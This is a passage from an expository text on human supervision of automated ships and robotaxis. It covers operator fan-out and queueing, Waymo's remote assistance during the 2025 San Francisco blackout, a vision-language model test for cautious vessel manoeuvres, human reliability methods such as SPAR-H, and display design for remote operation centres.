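Five factors with two conditions each make 32 combinations, and the experiment had 32 participants. If the groups were balanced, each result compares 16 people with 16 others. A comparison of that size can reliably detect only large differences, so the experiment does not show that gamers and navigators are equally good. Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported in an earlier version with the same title that gamers had an advantage in some combinations of fleet size and decision support. Those comparisons would involve smaller groups, which may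 be why the published summary does not emphasise them.

Everyone did the handover first, so they had already practised once by the time they had to detect an event for themselves. This makes it hard to tell whether the automation's warning helped. The three results on vessels, time and decision support are more convincing, partly because they match what would be expected from the time budget. Cheng and colleagues have since analysed the operators' errors in the same data.

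As of 2025, Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one person could reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. Most remote operation centres still assign one operator to each vessel.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for the largest number of vehicles that one person could manage. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced the idea in 2003 and called this number the fan-out:

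fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can perform acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it. If a ferry can run alone for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of work, the operator can look after nine others while it runs, for ten in all.

With ten ferries, however, the operator would be busy all the time. Each ferry needs 2 minutes in every 20, so each adds 10 percentage points to the operator's utilisation, the share of time spent working. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit. In a simulated missile-control task, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain found in 2007 that performance fell when people were busy more than about 70% of the time. By that standard, the operator could manage seven ferries.

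The operator also has to remember which ferry is where. Cummings and her colleagues later added waiting time to the formula, including the delay when an operator must catch up after losing track of a vehicle. If catching up takes a minute, each interaction lasts 3 minutes and the fan-out falls from ten to seven. The operator can then supervise only four ferries if utilisation is to stay below 70%. Improving the display could matter as much here as improving the automation.

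The European research project MUNIN proposed that one operator ashore could look after six cargo ships by actively checking each for 5 minutes, then passively watching them all for half an hour. The operator would be actively occupied half the time. This schedule may suit the open ocean, but it works only if no ship needs help while the operator is checking another.

The driverless taxi companies that answered Senator Markey did not say how often their remote staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much spare capacity Waymo's remote staff had in February 2026, when there was one agent for about every 43 vehicles. If each request took 30 seconds, agents at that ratio would be busy 70% of the time when each car asked for help about once every half-hour.

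### What happens when requests queue

Fan-out is calculated as if each request arrived just as the operator finished the last one. Real requests arrive irregularly, so some wait even when the operator has spare time overall. The next table gives the average wait for requests that take 30 seconds on average to handle, assuming they arrive at random and operators answer them in order of arrival.

| Utilisation | Average wait with one operator | Average wait with ten operators sharing a queue |
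|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 70% | 70 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | 50 seconds |

Waits grow rapidly as utilisation approaches 100%. At 95%, operators have only a little less spare time than at 90%, but the average wait more than doubles. Sharing a queue helps greatly, because a request waits only if all ten operators are busy at once. This is a strong reason to use a common pool of agents, as Waymo does, instead of assigning particular cars to each person. Pooling helps less with ships, because whoever is free may know nothing about the ship that needs help.

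Pooling works as long as the vehicles need help independently of one another. Suppose ten agents together normally receive 14 requests a minute and can answer 20. A power cut then causes 200 cars to ask for help at once. The last of these waits about 10 minutes, and because ordinary requests keep arriving, the queue takes about 33 minutes to clear. Over the whole hour, however, the agents receive 1,040 requests and could have answered 1,200, so a manager looking at hourly averages would see a team busy 87% of the time and might conclude that it had coped.

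Requests during the surge can also take longer to assess. If every request now involves a dark, crowded junction that takes an agent 45 seconds to assess instead of 30, the team can answer only about 13 a minute. In normal conditions 14 arrive each minute, so the queue would keep growing even after the initial surge.

### The San Francisco power cut

A real surge in requests to agents occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, after a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent that they can go. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo reported that a car that has requested confirmation waits until an agent answers. It also reported that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11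 p.m.

The cars managed fairly well at first. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, later told city supervisors that the length and scale of the blackout and the cars' caution at dark signals had together caused the difficulty. The Voice of San Francisco reports that by evening, requests were increasingly overloading the remote staff. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a "concentrated spike" that created a backlog, and acknowledges that some late responses added to congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

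The total number of requests may not have been large. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had needed a 30-second answer, requests spread evenly over the 11 hours would have kept only about five agents busy. The backlog therefore suggests that requests came in bursts, took much longer to answer, reached too few suitable agents or were repeated. Waymo has not published enough detail to tell which.

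Poor communications may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disrupted mobile phone networks. A car with a poor connection could wait for an answer even if an agent was free. But Waymo's own account of a backlog is good evidence that staffing was at least part of the problem.

The requests also depended on one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answered the car at the back of a line could not get it moving until the car in front had left. In such a line, the order in which agents answer matters, and a system that treats each car separately may not find a useful order.

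SFCTA, San Francisco's transport authority, reports at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a Waymo car manually. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's 829 vehicles unless the authority counted a car again each time it stopped.

Emergency staff who tried to report these cars also had to wait. The city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and at least one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The hotline needs enough staff for emergencies in which everybody needs it at once, even though a few dozen calls would be a small number for a call centre on an ordinary day.

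Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are not fully separate, because the software's rule about when to ask for help determined how much work the staff received. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale. Staff who can easily handle such checks for a few dozen cars can be overwhelmed when hundreds of cars meet the same problem.

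Waymo's remedy is to reduce the number of requests. In a regional power cut, the company can now send instructions to the whole fleet. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (ABC7 News, 2026) quotes Jain telling the supervisors that cars at dark signals then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Fleet-wide instructions should prevent the same surge, but they also replace many separate judgements with one, so a mistake could affect every car that receives them.

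### Automation that buys time

Another way to help operators take over in time is to increase the time available. If a vehicle can keep itself safe for a few minutes, the operator's speed matters less. A car can do this by stopping, although events in San Francisco showed that a stopped car can be safe itself and still endanger people elsewhere. A ship may be unable to stop in time, or may stop somewhere unsafe.

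Christensen and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and answers in text, could choose a cautious manoeuvre while the operator catches up on the situation. After an alert, their software takes one camera image and draws up to 15 short, straight, numbered paths across open water. The model picks a path or the option to hold position, and the vessel carries out the choice at 1 knot. The operator can override it with a joystick at any time. If the model gives no valid answer, the vessel holds position.

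The researchers tried this on 40 harbour scenes photographed from a small research vessel. Ten showed a flag warning of divers, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a warning sign. The researchers used AI to add the fires and signs to real photographs. At least 11 people judged each scene and marked which options they found acceptable and which was best. The researchers then compared the model's majority choice from three attempts with the choices of five simple rules that ignored what the scene meant. The table includes two of these rules.

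| Method | Scenes with an acceptable choice | Scenes with one of the raters' best choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting | 27 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Always hold position | 18 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 20 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Holding position was acceptable in fewer than half of the scenes, so a ship that always stops and waits for help would often do something people consider unwise. The model did better, but it still made an unacceptable choice in about a third of the scenes. Its advantage is uncertain because there were only 40 scenes. The 95% confidence interval is 52% to 80% for the model's acceptable choices and 31% to 60% for holding position.

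The fire scenes allowed a more direct measure of safety. After a minute in simulation, the model's choices left the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire, while keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer. Results for the model's choices ranged from 19.5 metres further away to 0.9 metres closer. The distances are small because the vessel moves slowly in this mode, which also gives the operator more time to correct a bad choice.

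The model's response time must also fit within the time available. GPT-5 took about 16 seconds on its low setting. The test vessel started from rest, but a ship at 10 knots would travel more than 80 metres in that time. On its minimal setting, GPT-5 answered in under 7 seconds and made an acceptable choice in 24 scenes. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be both faster and more accurate.

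The models described scenes better than they chose paths. The best model scored 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 for recognising the hazard, its implications and a sensible response, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in less than 6 seconds. GPT-5 marked the descriptions, which might have favoured OpenAI's models, although it was not told which model had written each one. OpenAI's models also did best when people judged the choices of path.

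Many failures involved small, inconspicuous hazards. Almost two-thirds of the descriptions of scenes with a diver's flag scored in the lowest quarter of all descriptions. Some of these still recommended slowing down or keeping clear, though the model had not recognised the flag. An operator who reads sensible advice during a takeover could easily assume that the model had detected the hazard, and not look for it.

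Christensen and colleagues also ran the system five times on the water with a diver's flag, using a slower setting that took about 30 seconds to answer. Each time, the vessel began its manoeuvre, and an operator ashore took control and brought it safely to the dock. They triggered the alert by hand, so the runs did not show whether an automatic monitor would have raised it in time. In a separate small test, such a monitor could detect unusual maritime scenes. If it misses a hazard, the vessel carries on under its normal automation and the operator gets no extra time.

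## Estimating how often operators will err

A time budget shows whether an operator can take over soon enough, but not how often operators will fail to do so. To estimate how often they will fail, engineers use human reliability analysis, a family of methods that came mainly from the nuclear industry. The analyst breaks a task into steps, identifies how a person could fail at each, and lists influences that make failure more likely, such as too little time or a poor display. The analyst then gives each failure a probability. For ships run from shore, the lists of possible failures are already useful, but the probabilities are based on very little evidence.

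### Breaking the task down

In *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships*, Ramos, Utne and Mosleh (2019) analysed what an operator ashore would have to do to avoid a collision. They divided the job into smaller and smaller tasks, sorted these with a model of how people take in information, decide and act, and then identified how each task could fail. For example, the operator might not recognise an object, misread a display, or send a command too late. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) counts 22 errors in the resulting list. One of them, sending a command to the wrong ship, is impossible for an officer on a bridge, who controls only one ship.

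Lynch applied a similar method to an environmental survey by an uncrewed vessel whose control system was still in development. The task analysis has 421 operations, but an operator would perform only 55 of them on a survey that went to plan, and 71% of those 55 are checks. Lynch then examined every operation using the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), which gives the analyst a standard set of errors to consider, such as omitting an action or doing the right thing to the wrong object. Lynch identified 510 possible errors. The largest group contains 166 errors in which the operator fails to do something, such as take manual control.

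Lynch rated 94% of the errors as unlikely, though 73 of the unlikely ones could endanger the vessel. Lynch based these ratings on documents written by specialists in the system and left checking them against real operations to later work. The total of 510 errors depends on how finely an analyst divides the task, so it does not measure danger. The list does not include losing contact with the vessel, because SHERPA covers only what the operator does. If contact were lost, the vessel would hold its position or go to a safe area by itself.

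Some evidence suggests that SHERPA predicts the errors people actually make. In 1996, Christopher Baber and Neville Stanton compared its predictions with the mistakes people made at a London Underground ticket machine and found good agreement. In *Using SHERPA to predict design-induced error on the flight deck*, Harris and colleagues (2005) wrote that validation studies had placed it among the best tools of its kind, but that nobody had yet validated any such technique for aviation. But a ticket machine is much simpler than a remote operation centre, and predicting which errors are possible is easier than predicting how often they will happen.

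### A worked example with SPAR-H

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is one of the simpler methods for estimating the probability that an operator will err. The Idaho National Laboratory developed it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission's staff have since produced another method (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022), but the reasoning is easier to follow in SPAR-H.

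The analyst begins with a nominal error rate. This is 0.01 for a diagnosis, which covers any kind of thinking, and 0.001 for a simple action such as pressing a button. The analyst then judges eight influences, each of which has a multiplier:

error probability = nominal rate × product of the eight multipliers

With several bad influences, this product can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. If three or more of the multipliers are above 1, the analyst therefore uses a corrected formula, where N is the nominal rate and M is the product of the multipliers:

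error probability = N × M ÷ (N × (M − 1) + 1)

In this example, the gyrocompass drifts again, but on an uncrewed ship. An alarm alerts an operator ashore that the two compasses show different headings, and the operator has to work out which one is wrong before the ship reaches shallow water. The multipliers below come from the method's 2005 manual, by David Gertman and colleagues.

| Influence | Judgement | Multiplier |
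|---|---|---|
| Available time | The operator has 20 minutes and needs about 15 | 1 |
| Stress | Normal | 1 |
| Complexity | Moderate, because either compass could be wrong | 2 |
| Experience and training | Normal | 1 |
| Procedures | Adequate | 1 |
| Displays and controls | Poor, because the ship's movement over the ground is on a screen that the operator cannot see from the controls | 10 |
| Fitness for duty | Normal | 1 |
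| Work processes | Normal | 1 |

The estimated probability that the operator gets the diagnosis wrong is 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2, or one in five. Possible errors in switching the steering to the other compass add only 0.001. The next table shows how the diagnosis estimate changes if the analyst changes one judgement and leaves the others alone.

| Changed judgement | New multiplier | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
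| The display is adequate | 1 | 2% |
| The problem is not complex | 1 | 10% |
| The operator is tired | 5 | 50% |
| The time is barely adequate | 10 | 67% |
| The operator has under six months' relevant experience | 10 | 67% |
| The display is misleading | 50 | 100% |

Analysts could reasonably disagree about several of these choices. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) counts faulty instruments as misleading, and the gyrocompass is certainly faulty. But the operator also has a correct satellite reading on another screen, so an analyst might rate the display as poor instead. The estimate is that the operator always fails if the display is rated misleading, but usually succeeds if it is rated poor. Analysts could also disagree about whether 20 years on a ship's bridge count as relevant experience for a job ashore.

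The correction can also produce an odd result, lowering the estimate when conditions get worse. With a misleading display, the estimated chance of error is 100%, because only two influences are bad and the first formula applies. If the operator is also tired, the corrected formula applies and the estimate falls to 83%. An analyst who compared the two designs by these estimates alone might choose the wrong one.

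Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one difficulty twice. If a problem takes a long time because it is complex, the analyst should adjust for either the time or the complexity, unless each is a separate problem. They also tell analysts to use a multiplier of 1 when they lack the information to judge an influence. This rule is practical for a nuclear plant with decades of records, but in a new remote operation centre, an analyst who knew nothing about the staff or the screens would arrive at a reassuringly low error rate of 1%.

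The estimate also has to allow for errors that depend on each other. Suppose a colleague sits beside the operator and would also fail one time in five. If their errors were independent, both would fail 4% of the time. If their errors are highly dependent, for example because they are looking at the same screens, the manual gives the colleague a 60% chance of failing when the operator has failed, so both fail 12% of the time.

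In 2007, Boring and Blackman traced most of the multipliers to an earlier method for nuclear plants, where trained control-room crews have extensive written procedures. Even there, the predictions are uncertain. An international study at Halden in Norway compared analysts' estimates with the performance of 14 nuclear crews in a simulator. Estimates for the same event could differ by a factor of ten or more, and teams using the same method did not always agree.

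### Error rates measured in a simulator

Cheng and colleagues used the results of the NTNU experiment with 32 gamers and navigators, a better basis for their estimate than borrowed multipliers. In their scenario, an automated ferry stops to let one boat pass, which leaves the ferry in the path of a second boat. If the operator does not take over, the second boat hits the ferry. The researchers counted a takeover as late if it came after the collision.

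No operator took over late when 60 seconds were available. With 20 seconds, the share of late takeovers depended on how many ferries the operator was watching and whether the system gave a warning.

| Ferries supervised, with 20 seconds available | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 25% |
| Three, in heavier traffic | 25% | 100% |

This pattern is roughly what a method like SPAR-H would predict. A base rate of 6%, multiplied by four for each added difficulty, gives 6%, 25%, 25% and 100%. But there were so few trials that many other patterns would fit too. If operators failed 30% of the time in one of these conditions, four trials in a row would all succeed about 24% of the time, and eight in a row about 6% of the time. Even 32 successes out of 32 would be compatible with a true failure rate of 9%, which is far too high for a passenger ferry.

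Some takeovers were on time but still inadequate. When operators had 60 seconds, only 69% of takeovers were adequate. In the rest, at least one boat was already within about 15 metres (the combined length of the two vessels) when the operator took control.

The researchers combined these results in a Bayesian network, a diagram that links influences to outcomes and gives a probability for each combination. An analyst can enter what is known about a situation and read off the chance of failure. With three ferries, for example, the chance of a failed takeover is 31%. That figure assumes that half of all emergencies leave only 20 seconds, because half of the conditions in the experiment did. If only one emergency in ten were that urgent, the same data would give about 6%. To find the risk of a collision, an analyst would also need to know how often such emergencies occur, and cannot learn that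 from a simulator.

Cheng and colleagues drew a link in the network only where they found a statistically significant effect. They found none for experience, so the network treats navigators and gamers as equally reliable, although the experiment was too small to establish that they are.

### Ratings by experts

Most other estimates for ships controlled from shore come from asking experts. In *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) used Chinese reports of ship collisions to identify nine tasks, from watching the traffic to checking that a manoeuvre had worked. Ten experts, including masters, navigators and safety researchers, then discussed how each task could go wrong on a remotely controlled ship that still had some crew. They rated how often each error would happen, how serious it would be and how likely it was to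 go undetected.

Poor coordination with the automation, including failed handovers, ranked first, followed by inexperience in emergencies and then confusing screens. These priorities are sensible and consistent with accidents such as the John S. McCain's. But the scores are not error rates, so the score of 0.525 for confusing screens, on a scale from 0 to 1, does not mean that screens will confuse operators about half the time.

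Zhou and colleagues checked their model by confirming that its output rises when an expert's rating rises, and that two changes together have more effect than one. A model could pass these tests even if every expert were wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe their predictions as only a reference for planning and expect to improve the model once remote centres are operating.

*A hybrid human reliability analysis approach* (2024) calculates a single reliability of 0.888 for operating a remotely controlled ship, or about one failure in nine. Cheng and colleagues' failure rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the conditions, so a ship's owner can learn very little from a single figure given to three decimal places. Expert ratings are more useful for deciding what to test. If ten experts worry most about handovers, the next simulator experiment should include handovers.

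### Patterns in 30 groundings

Accident reports are another kind of evidence because they describe what people did on real ships. In *Human Machine Interaction Failure Modes in Maritime Grounding Accidents*, Kaci and Sharma (2026) used British investigators' reports on 30 groundings since 2012. They identified 569 decision points, moments when somebody's action or inaction affected the ship's margin of safety. They recorded which factors, such as fatigue, an ignored alarm or a missed message, were present at each point, then used statistics to find which factors tended to occur together.

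They found two main patterns. In "passive" navigation, an officer alone on the bridge relies on the automation, does not use the available information and fails to make a necessary decision. In "overloaded" navigation, a busy team communicates badly and acts late, sometimes because junior officers hesitate to challenge a senior one. The officer who slept as the NCL Salten ran ashore fits the first pattern, and the Manawanui's last few minutes are closer to the second.

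Every ship in the sample ran aground, so the study cannot show that either pattern makes a grounding more likely. If officers were alone in 60% of groundings and on 60% of all comparable watches, being alone would make no difference. If they were alone in 60% of groundings but on only 20% of comparable watches, ships with a lone officer would run aground six times as often as the others. Kaci and Sharma describe no comparison group of safe voyages, which is needed to tell these cases apart.

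Kaci and Sharma also conclude that groundings are not random events, because so few patterns explain so much of the variation. Some of this structure may come from the coding, since an omitted decision and an unused instrument can be two descriptions of the same moment and would then appear together. The 569 decision points are not independent either, because each accident supplied about 19 of them. They suggest building software that detects the two patterns on the bridge. Such software would raise false alarms when the same patterns occurred on ships that arrive safely, so it would be worth finding out first how often that happens.

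### Errors defined after the event

An analyst who picks out decision points already knows that the ship ran aground. Rasmussen argued in the 1980s that people usually decide what counts as a human error after the event. An investigator works backwards from the damage and tends to stop at a familiar cause that somebody knows how to correct. An operator's action often meets both conditions. If the investigator keeps tracing causes, the same action may turn out to result from a poor display or a short-handed crew.

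This is a particular problem for supervisors. A procedure can specify which button to press, but it can't cover a fault that nobody foresaw, so operators have to try things and see what happens. Rasmussen saw many errors as experiments that failed in an unforgiving environment. If the McCain had reached Singapore safely, its captain's decision to switch the steering to backup mode would probably have seemed prudent.

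In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it ended. Those who were told judged that ending more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Accident investigators face the same difficulty because they also know the outcome.

A simulator study can reduce the problem by applying one standard to every operator. Cheng and colleagues used the same distance limit for every takeover, so an operator who let the ferry get too close to a boat scored poorly even if the two didn't collide. Such data are scarce for real ships because few near misses are reported.

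### The 80% and 94% figures

People who promote automation often say that human error causes about 80% of accidents at sea. Zhou and colleagues quote 81.1%, from the European Maritime Safety Agency's 2022 review. The agency counted any accident in which investigators found a human action among the events or human behaviour among the contributing factors, a much wider category than wrong decisions on the bridge.

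An older estimate, that human error contributes to 75% to 96% of marine accidents, comes from Anita Rothblum of the US Coast Guard, who collected studies of particular kinds of accident in 2000. Those studies gave 79% for groundings of towing vessels and 89% to 96% for collisions. Rothblum wrote that human error caused such accidents "at least in part", but people who repeat the range often omit that qualification. In 2021, Krzysztof Wróbel searched for the origins of the claim that human error causes 80% of accidents, in a paper whose title calls it a myth. The citations he followed often led to old studies or to other authors repeating the number. Lynch cites his work in arguing that accidents result from the design of whole systems and that analysts should not concentrate on the individual operator.

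The equivalent figure for roads is 94%, from a survey of 5,470 American crashes between 2005 and 2007 that NHTSA summarised in 2015. Investigators assigned each crash a "critical reason", usually the last failure before it happened, and in 94% of cases that was something the driver did or failed to do. NHTSA said that the critical reason was not the cause of the crash and did not assign fault. A crash in which a driver brakes too late on a badly lit bend counts towards the 94%, even if the poor lighting contributed.

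Neither figure measures how many accidents automation would prevent. In 2020, IIHS researchers re-examined the crashes in the same American survey and estimated that a self-driving car could avoid about a third of them just by seeing better than a person and never being drunk, tired or ill. Most of the others involved errors such as driving too fast for the conditions or misjudging what another driver would do. A self-driving car would prevent those only if its designers made it cautious and good at prediction.

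The percentages also leave out the accidents that people prevent. Suppose a fleet has 100 accidents a year and human error contributes to 80 of them. Automation prevents half of those 80, but its own faults and its supervisors' errors cause 15 new accidents. The crews had also been preventing 30 accidents a year by catching equipment failures early, and those accidents now happen because nobody is on board. The fleet then has 105 accidents a year, although the 80% figure was correct.

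Those numbers are invented, but researchers have looked for the same effect in real cases. In a 2017 study that Lynch cites, Wróbel and colleagues reviewed 100 accident reports and asked what would have happened if the ship had been uncrewed. They expected fewer collisions and groundings, but thought fires and structural failures could do much more damage with nobody on board to respond.

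## Designing displays and alarms for the supervisor

Estimates of operator error are rough, but they often show that the display is a source of error. In the SPAR-H example, replacing poor screens with adequate ones cut the estimated probability of a misdiagnosis by a factor of ten. That difference is large enough for a designer to act on, even if the exact figures are unreliable.

*Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) proposes basing displays on the constraints that a system obeys when it works properly. For example, cooling water should leave an engine as fast as it enters. A leak breaks this constraint wherever it occurs, so a screen that compares the two flows can reveal leaks that the designer did not foresee. Designers of control-room screens usually choose a set of possible faults and work out what an operator would need to see to diagnose each one. The paper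 points out that this method cannot cover a fault that nobody foresaw.

### Three principles for three levels of control

Vicente and Rasmussen wanted screens that do not force operators to reason about something they could handle by skill or by rule, but that still support reasoning when operators need it. Each of their three principles serves one of Rasmussen's levels of control.

For skill-based control, operators should be able to act directly on what they see. For example, a ship's officer could drag a waypoint across the chart instead of typing its coordinates, so that hand and eye work together. The display should also group small elements into larger ones. Skilled musicians read and play a group of notes as a unit, and an officer could similarly move a whole turn at once instead of moving each waypoint separately.

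For rule-based control, each cue should correspond consistently to one constraint. The pressuriser level at Three Mile Island was a reliable cue only in ordinary conditions. A display designed on Vicente and Rasmussen's principles would have shown the operators directly that the coolant had reached its boiling point. Such cues let an operator follow a simple rule and still be right in unusual conditions.

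For knowledge-based control, the screen should show the abstraction hierarchy, from the physical parts up to the system's purpose. Operators can then trace a loss of speed down to a failing pump without holding the whole chain of causes in their heads.

The principles matter because people tend to treat a display as complete. In a 1981 experiment by Erik Hollnagel, control engineers supervised a simulated process and often behaved as if its parts were arranged the way the screen showed them. When Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of possible faults with some branches missing, people gave too little weight to the missing causes, and technical experts did no better than novices. In a later study of management decisions, people with an incomplete diagram performed worse than people with no diagram.

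A designer can display a constraint only if somebody knows it and a sensor can measure it. Sensors are also noisy, so the two measured flows of cooling water will rarely match exactly. The designer has to decide how large a gap to highlight, and a bad choice will hide small leaks or raise false alarms.

### Where ecological displays helped and where they did not

The first experiment Vicente and Rasmussen report used a simulated plant with two heated reservoirs. One screen showed only the component settings and the values the operator had to achieve. The other added the flows of mass and energy between the components. People watched the plant for 25 to 30 seconds, then recalled its final state and diagnosed any fault. They had no training in diagnosis and received no feedback.

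The fuller screen led to better diagnoses, but mainly among people who already understood the theory of such plants. People who remembered the flows accurately also tended to diagnose accurately, while memory for the component settings made no significant difference. A display of the system's structure seems to help people who can already reason about it, but may be of little help to a remote operator who has never learned how a ship's steering works.

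Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) describe a more realistic test in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*. Six licensed crews took part, using a full simulator of their own type of nuclear plant. The test compared ecological displays of the turbine side of the plant with a computerised version of the original panels and with an improved version with some extra graphics. Plant procedures covered the faults in three scenarios but not in the other three. An expert awarded the turbine operators points, before and after the first alarm, for doing what other experts had judged best.

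The ecological displays gave a marked advantage before the first alarm when the procedures did not cover the fault, but made no difference in the other conditions. This supports the claim that showing constraints helps people notice unforeseen trouble. But the theory also predicts that such displays help operators work out what to do next, and that benefit did not appear. With only six turbine operators, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The expert could presumably see which display each operator was using, which may have affected the scores.

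Seppelt and Lee also applied the idea to cars in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*. They designed a display that combines the gap to the car in front, how fast it is closing and the time to collision into one changing shape. In a driving simulator, people with this display braked faster and more consistently when the traffic ahead slowed more sharply than the cruise control could. They could see the gap closing, so they did not have to wait for a warning. The driver still has to look at the display, which the San Antonio driver might not have done.

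Ecological displays have not transferred easily to every field. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014) reports that attempts to use them outside process control led to several concerns about usability and to misconceptions about the method.

### A screen for a remote operation centre

Equipping an operator ashore with a copy of the ship's bridge can make supervision harder. In a 2018 study, Man and colleagues had people monitor six cargo ships with an ordinary electronic chart, radar and video. Saghafian, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*, report that these tools reduced situation awareness, slowed decisions and made people more inclined to accept what the automation did. Participants also struggled to verify what the instruments showed.

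Suppose a 200-metre uncrewed ship is travelling at 16 knots when a ferry crosses from starboard. The collision-avoidance system plans to turn to starboard and pass behind the ferry, but a shoal lies 2 nautical miles along the new path. The table compares a conventional set of instruments with a redesigned screen based on the three principles.

| What the operator needs | Instrument by instrument | Redesigned screen | Main level supported |
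|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | A small label on the autopilot panel | A band across the chart that names the mode and its current task, such as avoiding the ferry | Rule-based |
| Authority | A list of control stations on another page | The name of whoever has control, beside each control | Rule-based |
| Safe water | Charted depths, the tide and the ship's draught, each in a different place | A shaded area where the ship has enough water now | Rule-based |
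| Time to danger | Distance on the chart, speed on the log and turning data in a manual | The minutes left in which a turn would still work | Rule-based |
| Intended path | A list of waypoints | A line on the chart that the operator can drag | Skill-based and knowledge-based |

With the conventional instruments, the operator can calculate that the ship will reach the shoal in 7.5 minutes. But the ship may travel 900 metres while turning away, so the last chance to order a turn comes after about 5.7 minutes. An operator who is busy with another ship for five minutes would have about 40 seconds left to order it. The redesigned screen calculates and shows the time left to order the turn.

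A display that shows which system has control addresses the problem on the Manawanui, where nothing on the levers showed that they were not steering the ship. If an operator moves a control that has no effect, a message beside it could name the system in charge and offer to transfer control. The screen should also show the rudder's actual position next to the ordered one, because the label naming the system in charge can be wrong.

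A cue should change when the condition it indicates changes. If the ship loses its satellite position, the screen could draw a circle around the estimated position whose radius grows by half a nautical mile every hour, and shrink the area marked as safe water to match. On the Royal Majesty, the radius would have reached about 16 nautical miles by the time of the grounding, and the officers could hardly have mistaken the estimated position for a reliable one.

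The redesigned screen is still limited by what the automation detects. If the sensors miss a kayak, the intended path looks as safe as it would in clear water. The screen should therefore mark the areas that the sensors cannot cover and let the operator call up the radar and video at once. A survey of 69 Swedish maritime pilots by Westin and Lundberg, which Saghafian and colleagues summarise, suggests that this danger is real. The pilots often used and valued a tool that predicts a ship's path, but they had trouble detecting errors in its sensors.

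This redesign is a proposal, and some parts have better support than others. A fair test would give operators both screens and then introduce a change of mode, a false position and an obstacle that the sensors miss. The missed obstacle matters most, because a clear display could do harm when it leaves out a hazard.

### Showing the automation's reasoning

Researchers have tested transparency, meaning the display of the automation's plans and reasons, more thoroughly than the rest of the supervisor's screen. For his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Koen van de Merwe developed a transparent display for a collision-avoidance system. He reviewed 17 earlier studies, observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they use, and refined the display in workshops with five navigators.

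*Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) describes a display whose layers follow the stages of a decision, showing what the system has perceived, how it reasons, what it has decided and what it plans to do. Operators can use the plan alone to check whether the path is clear. If they also see the inputs, they can notice that the system has missed a ship or applied the wrong rule.

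In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the system's display in 16 traffic situations. The traffic was either simple or complex, and the display had one of four levels of transparency. The researchers measured situation awareness, mental workload and how long the navigators took to understand what the system was doing.

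| Measure | Effect of more transparency | Effect of more complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | Worse overall, but transparency offset the loss in comprehension |
| Mental workload | No increase | Higher |
| Time to understand the decision and plan | Longer when the display included the reasoning | Longer |

The second row is evidence against part of the objection that explanations overload operators. Working out an unexplained manoeuvre also takes effort, so an explanation may replace some work as well as add some. The third row shows a drawback. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution in time-critical applications, and an operator with 20 seconds to take over may not have time for the extra reading. The navigators also only had to interpret the displays, so the experiment does not establish that better awareness would lead to better interventions.

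A second experiment had less favourable results. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) tested labels, diagrams and simulations of what the system expected to happen in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*. Participants preferred the aids that helped them foresee what would come next, but the aids did not improve every aspect of situation awareness. The researchers also noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. This may be because people stop looking for reasons to reject a manoeuvre once they see a coherent argument for it.

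Explaining a system can make people rely on it more without making it more reliable. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg tested an imperfect decision aid in a simplified collision-avoidance task. When they told participants beforehand what information the aid used, participants followed its recommendations more often and performed better.

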